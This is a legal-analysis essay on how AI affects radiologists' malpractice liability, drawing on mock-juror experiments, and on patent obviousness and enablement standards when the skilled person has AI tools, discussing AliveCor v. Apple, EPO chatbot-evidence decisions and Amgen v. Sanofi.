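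*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 106 of 142 people (about 75%) sided with the patient after the single reading, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) after the double reading. A difference that large would very rarely arise by chance. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes that 53% is close to the share found when no AI was involved, though that share comes from the earlier experiment.

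It is not obvious why participants judged the radiologist more kindly when she read the scan twice, since she missed the bleed both times. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that jurors may reward a deliberate process, while a single reading may look like passive deference to the AI. The point about deference is unconvincing, because the radiologist had rejected the AI's finding. Perhaps participants gave her credit for extra effort, or perhaps they trusted an opinion she had formed before AI could influence it. The study changed both the number of readings and whether one came before the AI's result, so it can't separate these explanations. A version with two readings after the flag would show which factor matters.

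Nobody has tested whether a double reading also protects a radiologist when the AI misses the disease. A hospital would want to know this before it changed its routine, because it would have to pay for the time a second reading takes on every scan, including the great majority that never lead to a lawsuit.

### Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

An earlier experiment found a similar penalty in treatment decisions. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer surveyed about 2,000 US adults in March 2020 and analysed responses from the 1,356 who passed their checks. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer who needs chemotherapy. An AI tool recommends either the standard dose of 900 mg every three weeks or a nonstandard dose of 4,500 mg. The doctor either accepts the advice or gives the other dose, and the patient is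 harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. They included doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The average ratings are easiest to compare when grouped by the dose the patient received.

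| Who rated the decision | Standard dose, as AI advised | Standard dose, against AI advice | Nonstandard dose, as AI advised | Nonstandard dose, against AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, later survey | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German doctors | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

In 2020, participants rated doctors 1.22 points more favorably when the AI tool supported the dose they gave, whichever dose it was. Giving the standard dose raised ratings by another 0.68 points. Tobia and colleagues call this pattern "follow both", since participants gave weight to both ordinary medical practice and the tool's advice. They also point out that the advice was wrong for this patient when doctors accepted it and right when they rejected it. Participants judged the doctors who accepted it more leniently.

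Tacconelli and colleagues found the same pattern among Americans and regard it as robust. But the tool's support made a difference of only 0.42 points, about a third of the earlier figure. The later survey excluded nearly half of its American participants, compared with about a third in 2020, so the drop may not reflect a change in public opinion. The size of the penalty is much less certain than its direction.

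German doctors were more lenient than laypeople, but they still rated the nonstandard dose 0.76 points lower when it went against the AI tool's advice. For the standard dose, the difference could be due to chance. A legal system that relies on experts instead of jurors may therefore still favour doctors who follow AI.

### Why a cautious doctor may defer

An AI flag can make it legally risky for a radiologist to trust her own reading, even if that reading is right 99% of the time. Suppose AI flags 1,000 brain scans on which a careful radiologist sees no bleeding, and she is right about 990 of them. If she trusts her own reading every time, 10 patients could be harmed. If all 10 sued and juries voted as Bernstein's participants did, she would lose about seven of the cases. If she follows the flag every time, nobody can sue her for a missed bleed, but 990 stroke patients wait for further tests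 before getting a drug they may need urgently.

Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, told Penn State that these biases discourage radiologists from contradicting AI, because "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high". Patients then bear the discomfort and anxiety of extra tests. Defensive medicine, the habit of ordering tests for legal protection, is older than AI, and the experiments show why it exists, since most participants sided with the patient even when no AI was involved. AI adds a list of the scans on which disagreeing with it would look worst. Some institutions keep that list permanently because they store AI findings with the images, according to *Radiologist burnout*.

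Agreeing with an AI system that found nothing did not clearly protect the radiologist unless participants also learned how rarely the system missed disease. So radiologists have a stronger legal incentive to investigate whatever AI flags than to relax when it flags nothing.

Deferring to AI is not always bad for patients. Medical Economics describes evidence that a doctor's involvement tends to make results worse once AI alone is reliably better at the task. But independent judgement still helps when a tool raises many false alarms or makes mistakes a doctor can catch. In a small study of chest X-rays, *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, radiologists missed 2.7% of abnormalities without AI and between 20.7% and 33.0% when the AI result wrongly showed no abnormality. Fear of a lawsuit would give them another reason to defer to AI.

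It is less clear how many doctors feel this fear. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) surveyed 65 radiologists who use AI to look for brain bleeds. About a third (32.3%) felt legally vulnerable if they overrode the tool, and one wrote that it could "frame" the radiologist. Only two of the 65 said they trusted the tool when it conflicted with their first impression. Some doctors may therefore order a test that AI suggests without believing that the patient needs it. However, the survey did not measure what the radiologists did.

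All ten physicians interviewed for *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) were also concerned about relying on AI without thinking critically, which could itself be negligent. One was unsure how a written record of accepting or rejecting the AI's advice would affect liability. The ratings Tobia and colleagues collected suggest that jurors are fairly forgiving of a doctor who follows wrong advice, but their vignette gave no sign that the doctor had followed it thoughtlessly.

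In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for laws to protect doctors when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *Docs' AI angst*). Such a law would do little for Bernstein's radiologist, because she disagreed with an AI that was right. It could also strengthen the incentive to defer to AI, since it would protect doctors who follow bad advice but not those who reject good advice.

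### From mock verdicts to real ones

All the radiology vignettes involve a missed disease, which reflects the kind of lawsuit radiologists usually face. AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs* reports that 71.3% of malpractice claims in radiology involve diagnostic errors, compared with 27.6% in other specialties. But no participant judged a radiologist who harmed a patient by following a false AI flag, such as by delaying a stroke patient's treatment or sending a healthy patient for a biopsy that punctured a lung. If jurors judged that radiologist as harshly as one who missed a disease, deferring to the AI would be less safe for radiologists than these experiments suggest.

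The lack of expert witnesses is a more serious limit. Participants in the *Nature Health* study read a short definition of the duty of care, which required the skill "ordinarily used by radiologists", and had to guess what radiologists ordinarily do. In a California courtroom, the patient would usually need an expert to testify that a careful radiologist would have acted on the flag. The radiologist's expert could disagree and tell the jury how many false flags the system raises, which the experiment suggests might remove much of the penalty. The mock verdicts are best read as impressions that jurors may have before they hear from experts.

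Participants also decided alone, whereas real jurors deliberate. Discussion might correct a first impression, especially if someone reminds the others of the judge's instructions, but it could also magnify one. If 12 randomly chosen jurors voted as Bernstein's participants did in the bleed case, a majority would initially side with the patient in about 56% of juries when no AI was involved and in about 92% when AI had flagged the bleed. If discussion usually favoured the initial majority, the 17-point gap in individual votes would become a much larger gap in jury verdicts.

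An experiment outside medicine gives some idea of how mock jurors respond to legal instructions. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained 199 Americans in the legal meaning of fault and asked them to divide it among the people and companies involved in harm from generative AI, such as lost data. The law does not treat AI as a person that can be at fault, but 36% of participants gave it some of the blame. The researchers then told them that this was not allowed. In 27% to 73% of the responses that had blamed the AI, depending on the counting method, some of that blame moved to the victim or the user instead of all going to the company that had deployed the system.

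In a hospital, the person using the AI is often the doctor. Bettelheim cites Johns Hopkins University research in which people consistently considered physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. Instructing jurors that AI cannot be at fault might therefore lead them to blame the doctor more.

Nguyen and colleagues also explained to participants how their percentages would affect compensation. Few moved a percentage across a threshold that changed who would pay, and those who did gave other reasons, such as a new argument or a new assumption about the facts. Jurors who hold an AI flag against a radiologist might likewise attribute their verdict to how visible the bleed was, which would make it hard to tell whether they had followed the judge's instructions.

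## When an invention is obvious to someone who has AI

A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, usually for up to 20 years from the filing date. The public should not lose free use of an idea that any competent engineer would have reached, so patent examiners reject inventions that would have been obvious to an ordinary person in the field. If AI is now part of an engineer's ordinary equipment, more ideas are within her reach, so fewer should qualify for patents.

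### Building the skilled person

Under section 103 of the US Patent Act, an inventor gets no patent if the invention as a whole would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field before the filing date. In *Graham v. John Deere* (1966), the Supreme Court told judges to establish what the prior art contained, how the invention differed from it, and the level of ordinary skill in the field. In *The Struggling Hypothetical*, Ni (2026) describes how judges construct this hypothetical person in three steps: they choose a field, set a level of skill, and decide how much creativity to allow.

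Judges identify the skilled person's field by reading the patent application. The field can cover several disciplines if people in the industry normally combine them, and the skilled person can stand for a whole team. Judges then presume that the skilled person knows every public document in the field, which no human does. The presumption does not cover confidential company files.

Because the law already presumes that the skilled person knows all the relevant prior art, AI's ability to search changes the legal standard less than it seems to. If a forgotten thesis from 1974 describes half of an invention, the skilled person is presumed to have read it, and AI only makes an examiner more likely to find it. AI could still affect which fields count as relevant. Courts normally ignore documents from unrelated fields because a human specialist would not look there, but Perritt (2026), in *Flash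 of Inspiration*, argues that this reason is weaker when an AI system can search every field and explain what it finds.

To set the level of skill, the Federal Circuit, the US appeals court for patent cases, looks at five factors:

- the problems that people in the field encounter
- how earlier workers solved them
- how quickly innovations appear
- how sophisticated the technology is
- how educated the people working in the field are

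In a 2021 drug case, the US patent board accepted that a person of ordinary skill would be a chemist with either a doctorate and two years' experience or a bachelor's degree and seven years' experience.

Judges also assume the skilled person has ordinary laboratory tools. In *In re Kubin* (2009), the inventors claimed a gene that carries the instructions for a known protein. The Federal Circuit found the gene obvious because methods for copying and reading genes were by then well known and reliable. Judges had once considered such work unpredictable, but better tools had made it predictable. The same court had said in *Pfizer v. Apotex* (2007) that work can be routine even if it takes a lot of time and money.

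The Supreme Court added creativity to the standard in *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007), describing the skilled person as "a person of ordinary creativity, not an automaton", who can combine known ideas without a written suggestion to combine them. A challenger still has to show that the skilled person had a reason to combine the ideas and a reasonable expectation of success. An invention may also be obvious to try if the skilled person faced a limited number of known and predictable options. Ni points out that the Court set no upper limit on ordinary creativity.

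The outcome of a patent case can depend on how much creativity judges attribute to the skilled person. Perritt describes a scale by the legal scholar Jonathan Darrow, in which the skilled person might know how to ride a bicycle, build one, design one, or invent new bicycle technology. Darrow complains that courts have moved towards the top of the scale, where the skilled person is a researcher, to whom far more is obvious than to a mechanic. An AI system that proposes designs could move the skilled person further up the scale, even if nobody in the field became more talented.

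### What *AliveCor* decided

Among American decisions, commentators most often discuss the Federal Circuit's *AliveCor, Inc. v. Apple Inc.* (2025) in this context. AliveCor had patents on a smartwatch that tracks the wearer's pulse with an optical sensor. If the pulse becomes irregular, the watch tells the wearer to record an electrocardiogram (ECG), a trace of the heart's electrical activity. Some of the patents' claims (the numbered sentences that define what an owner can stop others from doing) added only that a machine learning algorithm would detect the irregular rhythm.

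Apple relied on three older documents. One described a wrist device with both sensors, a 1997 paper used machine learning to classify heartbeats from ECGs, and a 2012 paper used it to reduce false alarms in intensive care by combining up to 114 measurements. AliveCor objected that the papers had not used machine learning in the way its watch did. The court replied that a skilled person is not an automaton and could apply the idea to that use. AliveCor's claims did not require any particular algorithm, so Apple only had to show that using machine learning "generally" was obvious. If AliveCor had claimed a specific new algorithm, Apple would have needed evidence about that algorithm.

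Ni reads the decision as endorsing a skilled person who has access to machine learning, which goes further than the court did. Machine learning was part of the watch that AliveCor claimed, and the court held that the skilled person would have thought to include it. Neither side argued that the skilled person would have used machine learning to invent the watch. It can be obvious to build a calculator into a cash register even if nobody would use a calculator to design the register.

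The decision still suggests what a challenger would have to prove. The patent board had found that people in the field had "both interest and success" in adapting machine learning to biomedical problems. A company trying to show that chemists routinely find drugs with AI would need a similar finding about chemists. The court also let Apple rely on a heart specialist who had no experience with complex algorithms, because the claims required only a general understanding of machine learning.

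In 2022, a judge at the US International Trade Commission had upheld several claims of the same patents. He thought Apple's case for obviousness was strong but was outweighed by sales, other evidence, and unusual praise for the invention, some of it in a respected medical journal. AliveCor never showed the patent board this evidence, so the Federal Circuit refused to consider it. Evidence of how experts reacted at the time could become more valuable as AI makes it harder to guess what the skilled person would have thought.

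European law treats claims like AliveCor's in much the same way. In case T 1191/19, a European Patent Office board observed that merely applying machine learning to an existing field did not involve an inventive step, according to Managing IP's *Shedding light on the black box*.

### ChatGPT as a witness

The EPO has also considered whether a chatbot can show what the skilled person thinks. The textile machinery company Rieter had a patent on a way to safely start and stop part of a spinning machine, and its competitor Saurer challenged it. Lavigne and Loubet explain in *ChatGPT is not a skilled person* that Rieter used answers from ChatGPT to support its reading of certain terms in the claims.

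In T 1193/23 (April 2025), the EPO's Board of Appeal gave those answers no weight. IPPT's *ChatGPT cannot be considered representative of the skilled person* (2025) summarises its reasons. The user does not know what data the chatbot learned from, and the answer can depend heavily on the context and wording of the question. The popularity of chatbots was no reason to assume that an answer matched the skilled person's understanding at the relevant date. The board revoked the patent. GJE's *AI chatbot output as evidence at the EPO* reports that another board dealt with the same kind of evidence in T 206/22.

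Both cases were about what words in a patent mean, not about obviousness. They also considered ChatGPT as a source of evidence about what engineers understand, rather than as a tool that engineers use. A court could reject ChatGPT's answers as evidence of what engineers understand and still assume that every engineer has access to it. To prove that engineers ordinarily use a chatbot for a task, a party would call engineers to testify.

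A party could answer some of the board's objections by using a version of the model from before the relevant date, choosing one whose training data is public, and disclosing every prompt. At the EPO, examiners identify the closest earlier technology, work out what technical problem the invention solves compared with it, and ask whether the skilled person would have reached the same solution. epi Information's *Generative AI and the Problem Solution Approach* argues that giving this problem to a real AI model mixes an experiment with a legal fiction, an objection that better evidence would not answer. That is a good reason not to treat the model's answer as decisive. But human experts are real too, and tribunals use their evidence to decide what the fictional skilled person would have done, so an old model's answer could reasonably be one piece of evidence.

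The EPO Boards of Appeal's *T 0528/25* (February 2026) addressed inventions developed with AI. Stephen Thaler had applied for a patent on a food container. He named himself as the inventor on the form but attached a statement that his machine, DABUS, had conceived the invention. The board dismissed his appeal because the form and the statement contradicted each other. In passing, it said that an invention developed using AI may involve an inventive step, and quoted an earlier decision's statement that how an invention was made "apparently plays no role".

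The board did not say whether the skilled person is assumed to have AI. If she is, an inventor who spent ten years working without it will lose her patent whenever a common AI tool would have led ordinary researchers in her field to the same result. Carpmaels & Ransford's *AI and inventive step* (2026) therefore warns applicants that avoiding AI will not protect them. The firm also stresses that the EPO considers what the skilled person *would* have done, not what she *could* have done, and thinks it is still unclear whether AI is a routine tool in biotechnology and pharmaceuticals.

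### What the American patent office has said

In 2024, the US Patent and Trademark Office asked the public, among other things, whether the "person" in the test has to be human, how AI affects that person's level of skill, and how the office should decide which AI tools are in common use. Ni cites two responses from the drug industry. Amgen argued that a person with AI has extraordinary rather than ordinary skill. The main US trade group for drug companies said that AI drug discovery was recent and highly experimental. Both have an interest in keeping patents easy to get.

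In November 2025, the patent office issued revised guidance on whether someone who invents with AI can be named as the inventor. Perritt reports that under the guidance, AI systems are instruments "analogous to laboratory equipment", and the test of inventorship is the same whether or not the inventor used them. The guidance does not govern obviousness, but the comparison is relevant because the court in *Kubin* treated the skilled person as having ordinary laboratory equipment. It would be awkward for the office to treat AI as equipment for inventors but not for the skilled person.

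Examiners can already take AI into account without a special rule. Under the office's manual, they must apply the five factors and may draw on their own technical knowledge, so they can consider evidence that people in a field commonly use a particular tool. Perritt would go further and have the office officially recognise that the leading chatbots are available to skilled people. That would be too broad if it meant that people in every field use them to invent, because a chemist may use a chatbot for emails but never use one to choose a molecule.

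### Proposals for changing the test

Ni sorts the proposals by how far they depart from current law. The most cautious would keep the test as it is. Ni attributes this view to Connor Romm and Maurice Schellekens, among others. They hold that as AI becomes a normal tool, the standard rises from what a person can do unaided to what a person can do with AI, without any amendment to the law, as happened with gene sequencing. Ni's main objection is that examiners would have no reliable way to work out what a person with AI can do, because companies keep their models and data secret and the models' results vary.

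Kenny Truong would address the secrecy by requiring applicants to disclose their use of AI, so the patent office could learn which tools are common. But the office has said it will demand such information only rarely, and anything it considers important to the decision would become public when it grants the patent. That would give companies a reason to avoid patents or resist the demand.

Other scholars would define the equipment more precisely. Traficonte and Armstrong want to replace the lone practitioner with a team, and they suggest that the team may eventually need AI as well. Ni doubts that switching to a team would change many results, since courts can already give the skilled person a team's knowledge. Gurgula would give the skilled person the best AI available, relying on a 1989 English judgment that credited an imagined research team with the best available equipment. This standard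 avoids having to decide which model is average, but American law requires ordinary skill. The standard would also be unfair to a small company whose invention was obvious only with a model that few people could use.

Ryan Abbott's *Everything Is Obvious* (2019) proposes replacing the skilled person with an inventive machine once machines do the inventing in a field. The proposal is similar to the "reasonable computer" he suggested for negligence. A court could test whether a standard machine reproduces the invention, perhaps running several machines in parallel. The court would then examine a result instead of two experts' opinions about a hypothetical skilled person. The main objection is that the result depends on which machine the court picks, what data the machine gets and how many attempts it is allowed. A court could use only public data, whereas drug companies rely heavily on their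 own.

Ni would eventually replace the obviousness standard for new drug molecules with one of "inventive commercial viability". A company would tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) how its AI system works and what data it was trained on. The FDA would compare the molecule with others in its records. It would also review the company's application to begin human trials, as it already does within 30 days. The patent office would then decide whether the molecule was inventive and commercially viable.

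This would give the patent office help from an agency that receives far more data about drugs. But permission to start human trials is weak evidence that a drug will reach patients. Ni cites an industry figure that only 12% of the drugs that enter trials win approval. The "inventive" half of his standard also still requires someone to decide how far a molecule must differ from what others would have found, which was the original difficulty. He leaves that to the FDA or the patent office.

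### The fear that everything becomes obvious

Abbott expected machines to keep improving, so under his proposal every invention might one day be "obvious to commonly used computers". Patents would then end unless legislators changed the law. He was not especially alarmed, because if ordinary workers can invent whatever they need with a computer, society may no longer need patents to encourage invention.

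That answer is reasonable for a better bottle opener, but not for medicines. Estimates of the cost of developing a new drug range from $314 million to $4.46 billion. If AI made the molecule obvious, a company would still have to pay for clinical trials, and without a patent its competitors could copy the drug more easily. A legislature could reward trials in another way, such as by extending the period during which competitors may not rely on the trial data.

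Perritt, a retired law school dean with fifteen patents, thinks that some inventions will never be obvious, even to someone who has AI. He contrasts Thomas Edison, who had his staff try one possibility after another, with Nikola Tesla, who said that the idea for his motor came to him suddenly during a walk in a Budapest park. In his view, AI is good at Edison's method but cannot have flashes of insight, because it learns from what people have already written and nobody has yet written down a truly new idea. He concludes that an inventor should base her patent claims on the part that came to her in a flash.

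Perritt acknowledges a legal difficulty with this argument. In 1941, the Supreme Court said that an invention must show a "flash of creative genius". Congress rejected that test in 1952, when it wrote into section 103 that an invention does not lose its patent because of "the manner in which the invention was made". Perritt replies that he is not offering the flash as evidence. He means that an examiner will be unable to trace a path from the prior art to an invention that began with a flash. But if so, the examiner only needs to look for the path, and does not need to know whether there was a flash.

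Perritt's claim about AI is even weaker. No new invention appears in earlier writing, including those he accepts AI can reach by trial and error, so the lack of a written source doesn't distinguish Tesla's kind of invention from Edison's. Ni describes AI models that already design molecules nobody has made. Perritt's own example gives him little support. While developing a drone that protects farm animals, he thought of detecting a predator as anything that isn't a member of the flock, instead of training software to recognise foxes. But the question he recorded putting to four AI systems already contained that idea, so their answers can't show whether they would have produced it on their own.

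Another of his experiments is more reassuring about patents. In June 2025, he gave ChatGPT and Claude two of his patents, one for an amateur radio and one for a drone that exercises pets, and asked why anyone would think of combining them. The question was leading, but both said there was no reason. When he paired the pet drone with his cattle-herding drone, Claude said the combination would likely be found obvious. This was one inventor's informal test of models that are now old, but it shows that an AI system can judge some combinations obvious and others not.

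AI's ability to produce an invention doesn't show that a skilled person would have chosen it, which is the larger weakness in the fear that AI will make inventions obvious. A program that printed every possible arrangement of atoms would print every future drug, but nobody would know from the output which arrangements were useful as drugs.

### Third out of a million

Suppose chemists want a molecule that blocks a protein involved in a disease. A widely used AI model ranks a million candidates, and making and testing each one costs $1,000. A company tests one of them, finds that it works and applies for a patent. A team working down the list would have spent $3,000 to reach that molecule if the model ranked it third, but $40 million if the model ranked it 40,000th.

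| Approach | Molecule ranked 3rd | Molecule ranked 40,000th |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled person without AI | Not obvious, unless known drugs point to it | Same |
| Current test, once chemists ordinarily use the model | Probably obvious | Probably not obvious |
| Skilled person with the best available AI | Depends on how the best model ranks it | Same |
| Abbott's inventive machine | Obvious, if the standard machine also finds it | Not obvious, unless the machine can search that far |
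| Ni's commercial viability standard | Rank does not decide | Same |

The current test gives a sensible result for both molecules once the evidence shows that chemists ordinarily use the model. It denies a patent for the candidate that nearly any team would have tried and allows one for the candidate that nobody had a particular reason to try. If the test assumed a chemist without AI, the company could patent the third molecule on a list that its competitors also had.

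A molecule that the model ranks third is obvious only if the skilled person would also have had a reasonable expectation of success. The model's past record therefore matters as much as the molecule's rank. Suppose that 30% of the model's top ten candidates usually work. Any one of them will probably fail, but if the results are independent, the chance that at least one works is about 97%. A judge who considers the whole list will think success was likely, while a judge who considers only the third molecule may not. Carpmaels & Ransford expect the EPO to treat AI predictions much like other computer predictions, as useful but probably not decisive on their own.

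A rank of 40,000 does not guarantee a patent either, because obviousness depends on how far down the list an ordinary team would go. If teams normally test 100 candidates, they will never reach the molecule. But Ni describes laboratories in which robots test candidates and feed the results back to the AI. If such laboratories became common and tested 50,000 candidates a month for a few dollars each, a team would routinely reach the molecule, and *Pfizer* suggests that the amount of work would not make the molecule inventive.

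The company may have found the molecule in 40,000th place because its private model ranked it first. That model is not prior art, so the company could get its patent. Ni worries that inventions will look surprising only because the skilled person lacks the private data that companies use. The concern is strongest if every large drug company has an equally good private model, because finding the molecule would then be routine for all of them. If several companies independently find the same molecule within a few months, a court can treat that as a sign of obviousness without seeing anyone's model. A patent seems a fair reward for making the molecule public if only one company could have found it.

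### Which model, how many tries and what question

A challenger to the patent would probably want to show the court the model's output. Suppose that chemists commonly use three models, which rank the molecule 3rd, 900th and 40,000th. The challenger will present the model that ranked it 3rd, and the company will present the one that ranked it 40,000th. The court should ask how chemists in the field use these models. If they normally test only candidates that at least two models rank highly, they would have passed over this one.

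Ni notes that small changes to a model's settings or training data can greatly alter its performance, which makes the choice harder. Since *KSR*, the skilled person can make ordinary adjustments, and one adjustment might move a molecule from 40,000th place to third in the model's ranking. The challenger should have to show that chemists had a reason to make that adjustment before they knew about the molecule.

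Models that design new molecules can also give different answers to the same request. Suppose a model proposes the patented molecule in 5% of runs. If the challenger runs it 50 times, the chance of seeing the molecule at least once is about 92%. A printout of a successful run would look like proof of obviousness, although an ordinary team that ran the model once or twice would have had at least a 90% chance of missing the molecule. Courts could require each side to disclose every run, and then ask how likely the molecule is to appear in the number of runs an ordinary team would make.

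Testing whether an invention was obvious by asking an AI model can introduce hindsight through the question. A challenger who has read the patent knows which protein to target and which chemical family to mention, and each hint makes the right answer more likely. Asking whether a particular molecule would work reveals even more, because the difficult part was picking that molecule out of a million. A fair test would give the model only what a chemist would have known and wanted before the invention. Human experts are also prone to hindsight, but with a model, someone who has never seen the patent can write the question and run the test again.

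### Skill on the filing date

The skilled person has only the knowledge and tools that existed when the inventor applied. A court deciding in 2030 about an application from 2025 must therefore ignore any improvements in AI since 2025. Today's models may have learned from the patent itself or from later articles about it. They can also get dates wrong. When Perritt asked Claude to assess a patent, it confidently called the invention obvious because of a document filed three days after the application.

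Archiving models would reduce this problem. Ni mentions a proposal by Haque, Rose and DeSetto that the patent office keep its own generative models, perhaps indexed by month or even by day, as a record of what a skilled person could have got from them. The archive would help with chatbots and other general tools, whose suppliers often withdraw old versions, but less with specialised drug models, which companies adapt using their own data.

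The date rule also limits how quickly AI can make everything obvious. A more powerful model affects applications filed after people in the field have adopted it, but it does not cancel earlier patents. Suppose the model most chemists use ranks a molecule 40,000th until June, when a new version ranks it third and chemists quickly switch. A company that applied in May could keep its patent for 20 years, while one that found the same molecule independently in September would probably not get a patent, even if no one had applied before. Companies therefore have a strong reason to apply before the next model is released, perhaps before they have tested the molecule properly.

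American applicants can sometimes file a "continuation" application, which adds claims to an invention they have already described and keeps its original filing date. Ni warns that a drug company could use AI to explore the molecules closest to its first one and then argue that its original description covered them. A company adding claims in 2028 to a 2024 application would have the AI of 2028, but its claims might be judged by what was obvious to a skilled person with only the AI of 2024. Whether the claims succeeded would then depend on how much the original application had explained.

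## How much a patent must explain to readers who have AI

An inventor must also explain her invention well enough for other people to make and use it. This duty is called enablement, and she accepts it in exchange for a temporary monopoly. Section 112 of the US Patent Act requires her to describe the invention in "full, clear, concise, and exact" terms. European patent law has a similar requirement, called sufficiency of disclosure.

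A patent must explain an invention well enough for a skilled person in the field to make and use it, and the same person's ability determines whether the invention is obvious. Giving that person AI therefore makes the explanation requirement easier to meet but the obviousness test harder to pass. If a chemist's software can plan how to make a molecule, a patent on the molecule can leave out the instructions for making it, but the molecule is more likely to be obvious.

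### How much experimenting is too much

A patent can leave out what people in the field already know, and it can leave the reader some experimenting to do. The Federal Circuit set the limit in *In re Wands* (1988), writing that the key word is "'undue,' not 'experimentation'". It listed eight factors:

- how much experimentation the reader needs to do
- how much guidance the patent gives
- whether it includes working examples
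- the nature of the invention
- the state of the prior art
- the skill of people in the field
- how predictable the field is
- how broad the claims are

Jack Wands and his colleagues applied in 1980 for a patent on a hepatitis B test. It used antibodies, proteins the immune system makes to bind a particular target. To get suitable ones, a reader would have to fuse mouse cells with tumour cells and screen the results. The patent office objected that only 4 of the inventors' 143 promising cell lines, or 2.8%, had proved suitable. The inventors replied that they had fully tested only nine, so their success rate was 44%. The court agreed that the untested lines were not failures. Screening took a lot of work, but researchers knew how to do it and could expect it to succeed.

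AI could affect several of these factors because it can reduce the amount of experimentation, raise the skill of people in the field and make results more predictable.

### Amgen's 26 antibodies

Amgen and Sanofi sell competing antibody drugs that lower cholesterol by blocking a protein called PCSK9. Each company had patented its own antibody, identified by its sequence of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. In 2014 Amgen obtained two more patents, which claimed every antibody that binds to a particular part of PCSK9 and blocks it. Amgen listed 26 of these antibodies and described two ways to find others. Scientists could generate many antibodies and test them, or change a few amino acids in one that worked and test the result.

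In *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously held Amgen's claims invalid. The claimed class contained at least millions of candidates, and Amgen's two methods were little more than "research assignments". The Court summed up the rule as "the more one claims, the more one must enable". It borrowed an analogy from law professors, in which an inventor finds 26 combinations that open a lock with 100 tumblers, claims every combination that works, and tells everyone else to try combinations at random.

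Amgen did not have to describe every antibody. The Court said that a few examples can be enough if the patent also identifies a quality that makes the whole class suitable. In an 1895 case, two inventors had made a lamp filament from carbonised paper and claimed every fibrous or textile material. Thomas Edison found a suitable bamboo only after "painstaking experimentation". The inventors could not stop him from using it because they had not said what the suitable materials had in common.

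The decision also depended on the state of the science. Amgen's own expert testified that nobody could yet work out an antibody's three-dimensional structure from its sequence, and that anyone who did would win a Nobel Prize. Half of the 2024 chemistry prize went to two developers of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures. Predicting a structure is easier than predicting whether an antibody will block its target. But the Court said that how much experimentation is reasonable depends on "the underlying art", so better tools could lead to a different result.

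So far, courts have applied *Amgen* strictly. The US patent office's *Guidelines for Assessing Enablement in Utility Applications and Patents* (2024) describe a later case in which a company disclosed 11 antibodies but claimed a class that might contain millions. The Federal Circuit rejected the claim because readers would have had to repeat the inventors' trial and error. The guidelines tell examiners to keep using the *Wands* factors in every field of technology.

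### If AI can design the rest in a day

Suppose a company applies for a patent on every antibody that blocks a certain protein involved in a bowel disease, and the application lists 26 of them. Older laboratory methods rarely produce an antibody that works, but most researchers in the field use an AI model that can design new ones in a day.

Speed alone would not enable the rest, because a robot that tried a million lock combinations a day would still be guessing. A model that could work out the combinations from the shape of the lock would not be guessing, so a court should ask how often the model's designs work. If 40 in 100 do, a researcher who tests five has about a 92% chance of finding at least one that works, and her success rate is close to the one claimed in *Wands*. If only one in 10,000 works, she is doing the same trial and error as in *Amgen*, even if a machine does the testing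 overnight. The company could reply that *Wands* allows a considerable amount of routine work, and that argument would be stronger if most laboratories had such machines.

The model also has to work across the whole class. If the antibodies that block the protein fall into five structural families and the model can design only three, the claim is too broad. The model must also be available when the inventor files the patent, because that is when the patent must enable the skilled person. Amgen could not have saved its 2014 patents with a model released since.

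The same model may make the antibodies obvious. The cell-fusion method that Wands used eventually had this effect. In *Ex parte Erlich* (1992), the patent office's appeal board rejected claims to antibodies against a form of interferon, a protein already known to fight viruses. By 1980 so many researchers had succeeded with the method that a skilled person would have expected it to work again, and the board cited *Wands* as support. It also rejected claims to the particular antibodies that the inventors had made, because they had not shown an unexpected improvement. Wands and his colleagues, by contrast, had found that a type of antibody other researchers avoided worked unexpectedly well in a hepatitis test.

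The two tests can give different results because the skilled person has read the patent when a court considers enablement, but not when it considers obviousness. If the model could have designed the antibodies without the patent, the company's gain on enablement is offset by its loss on obviousness. The company can keep the gain if the patent supplied something the model needed. For example, if the company discovered that blocking this protein treats the disease, nobody had a reason to ask the model for such an antibody before that discovery.

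| On the filing date | Is the whole class enabled? | Is the claim obvious? | Does the broad claim survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reliable model; known target | No | Probably not | No |
| Common model designs the whole class; known target | Yes | Yes | No |
| Common model designs the whole class; company discovered the target | Yes | Probably not | Perhaps |
| Common model designs part of the class; known target | No | Yes | No |
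| Only the company's private model designs the class; known target | Only if the company discloses enough about it | Probably not | Perhaps, with that disclosure |

When a common model can design only part of the claimed class of antibodies, the company's claim fails the tests for both obviousness and enablement. The claim is invalid if it covers even one obvious antibody, and it is enabled only if a reader can make and use the whole class. A broad claim can therefore be more vulnerable when the available model is mediocre than when it is very good or when there is no model at all.

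If a patent claims one antibody and identifies it by its sequence, AI does not help the claim meet the enablement requirement, because a reader can already make the antibody from the sequence. AI can only weaken the claim, by making the antibody obvious.

The table's entry is "perhaps" because American law also has a written description requirement. The company must show that it possessed the whole class when it applied, usually by describing enough representative examples or a structure common to its members. A reader's AI does not obviously help the company meet this requirement, since the test concerns what the inventor possessed. The requirement therefore limits the risk that a company that discovers a target will also own every better antibody its competitors later design with AI.

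Companies should also have to describe the same skilled person on both tests. Amgen has argued that a person with AI has extraordinary skill, so it could not easily defend a broad claim by saying that ordinary readers would use AI to fill in what the patent leaves out.

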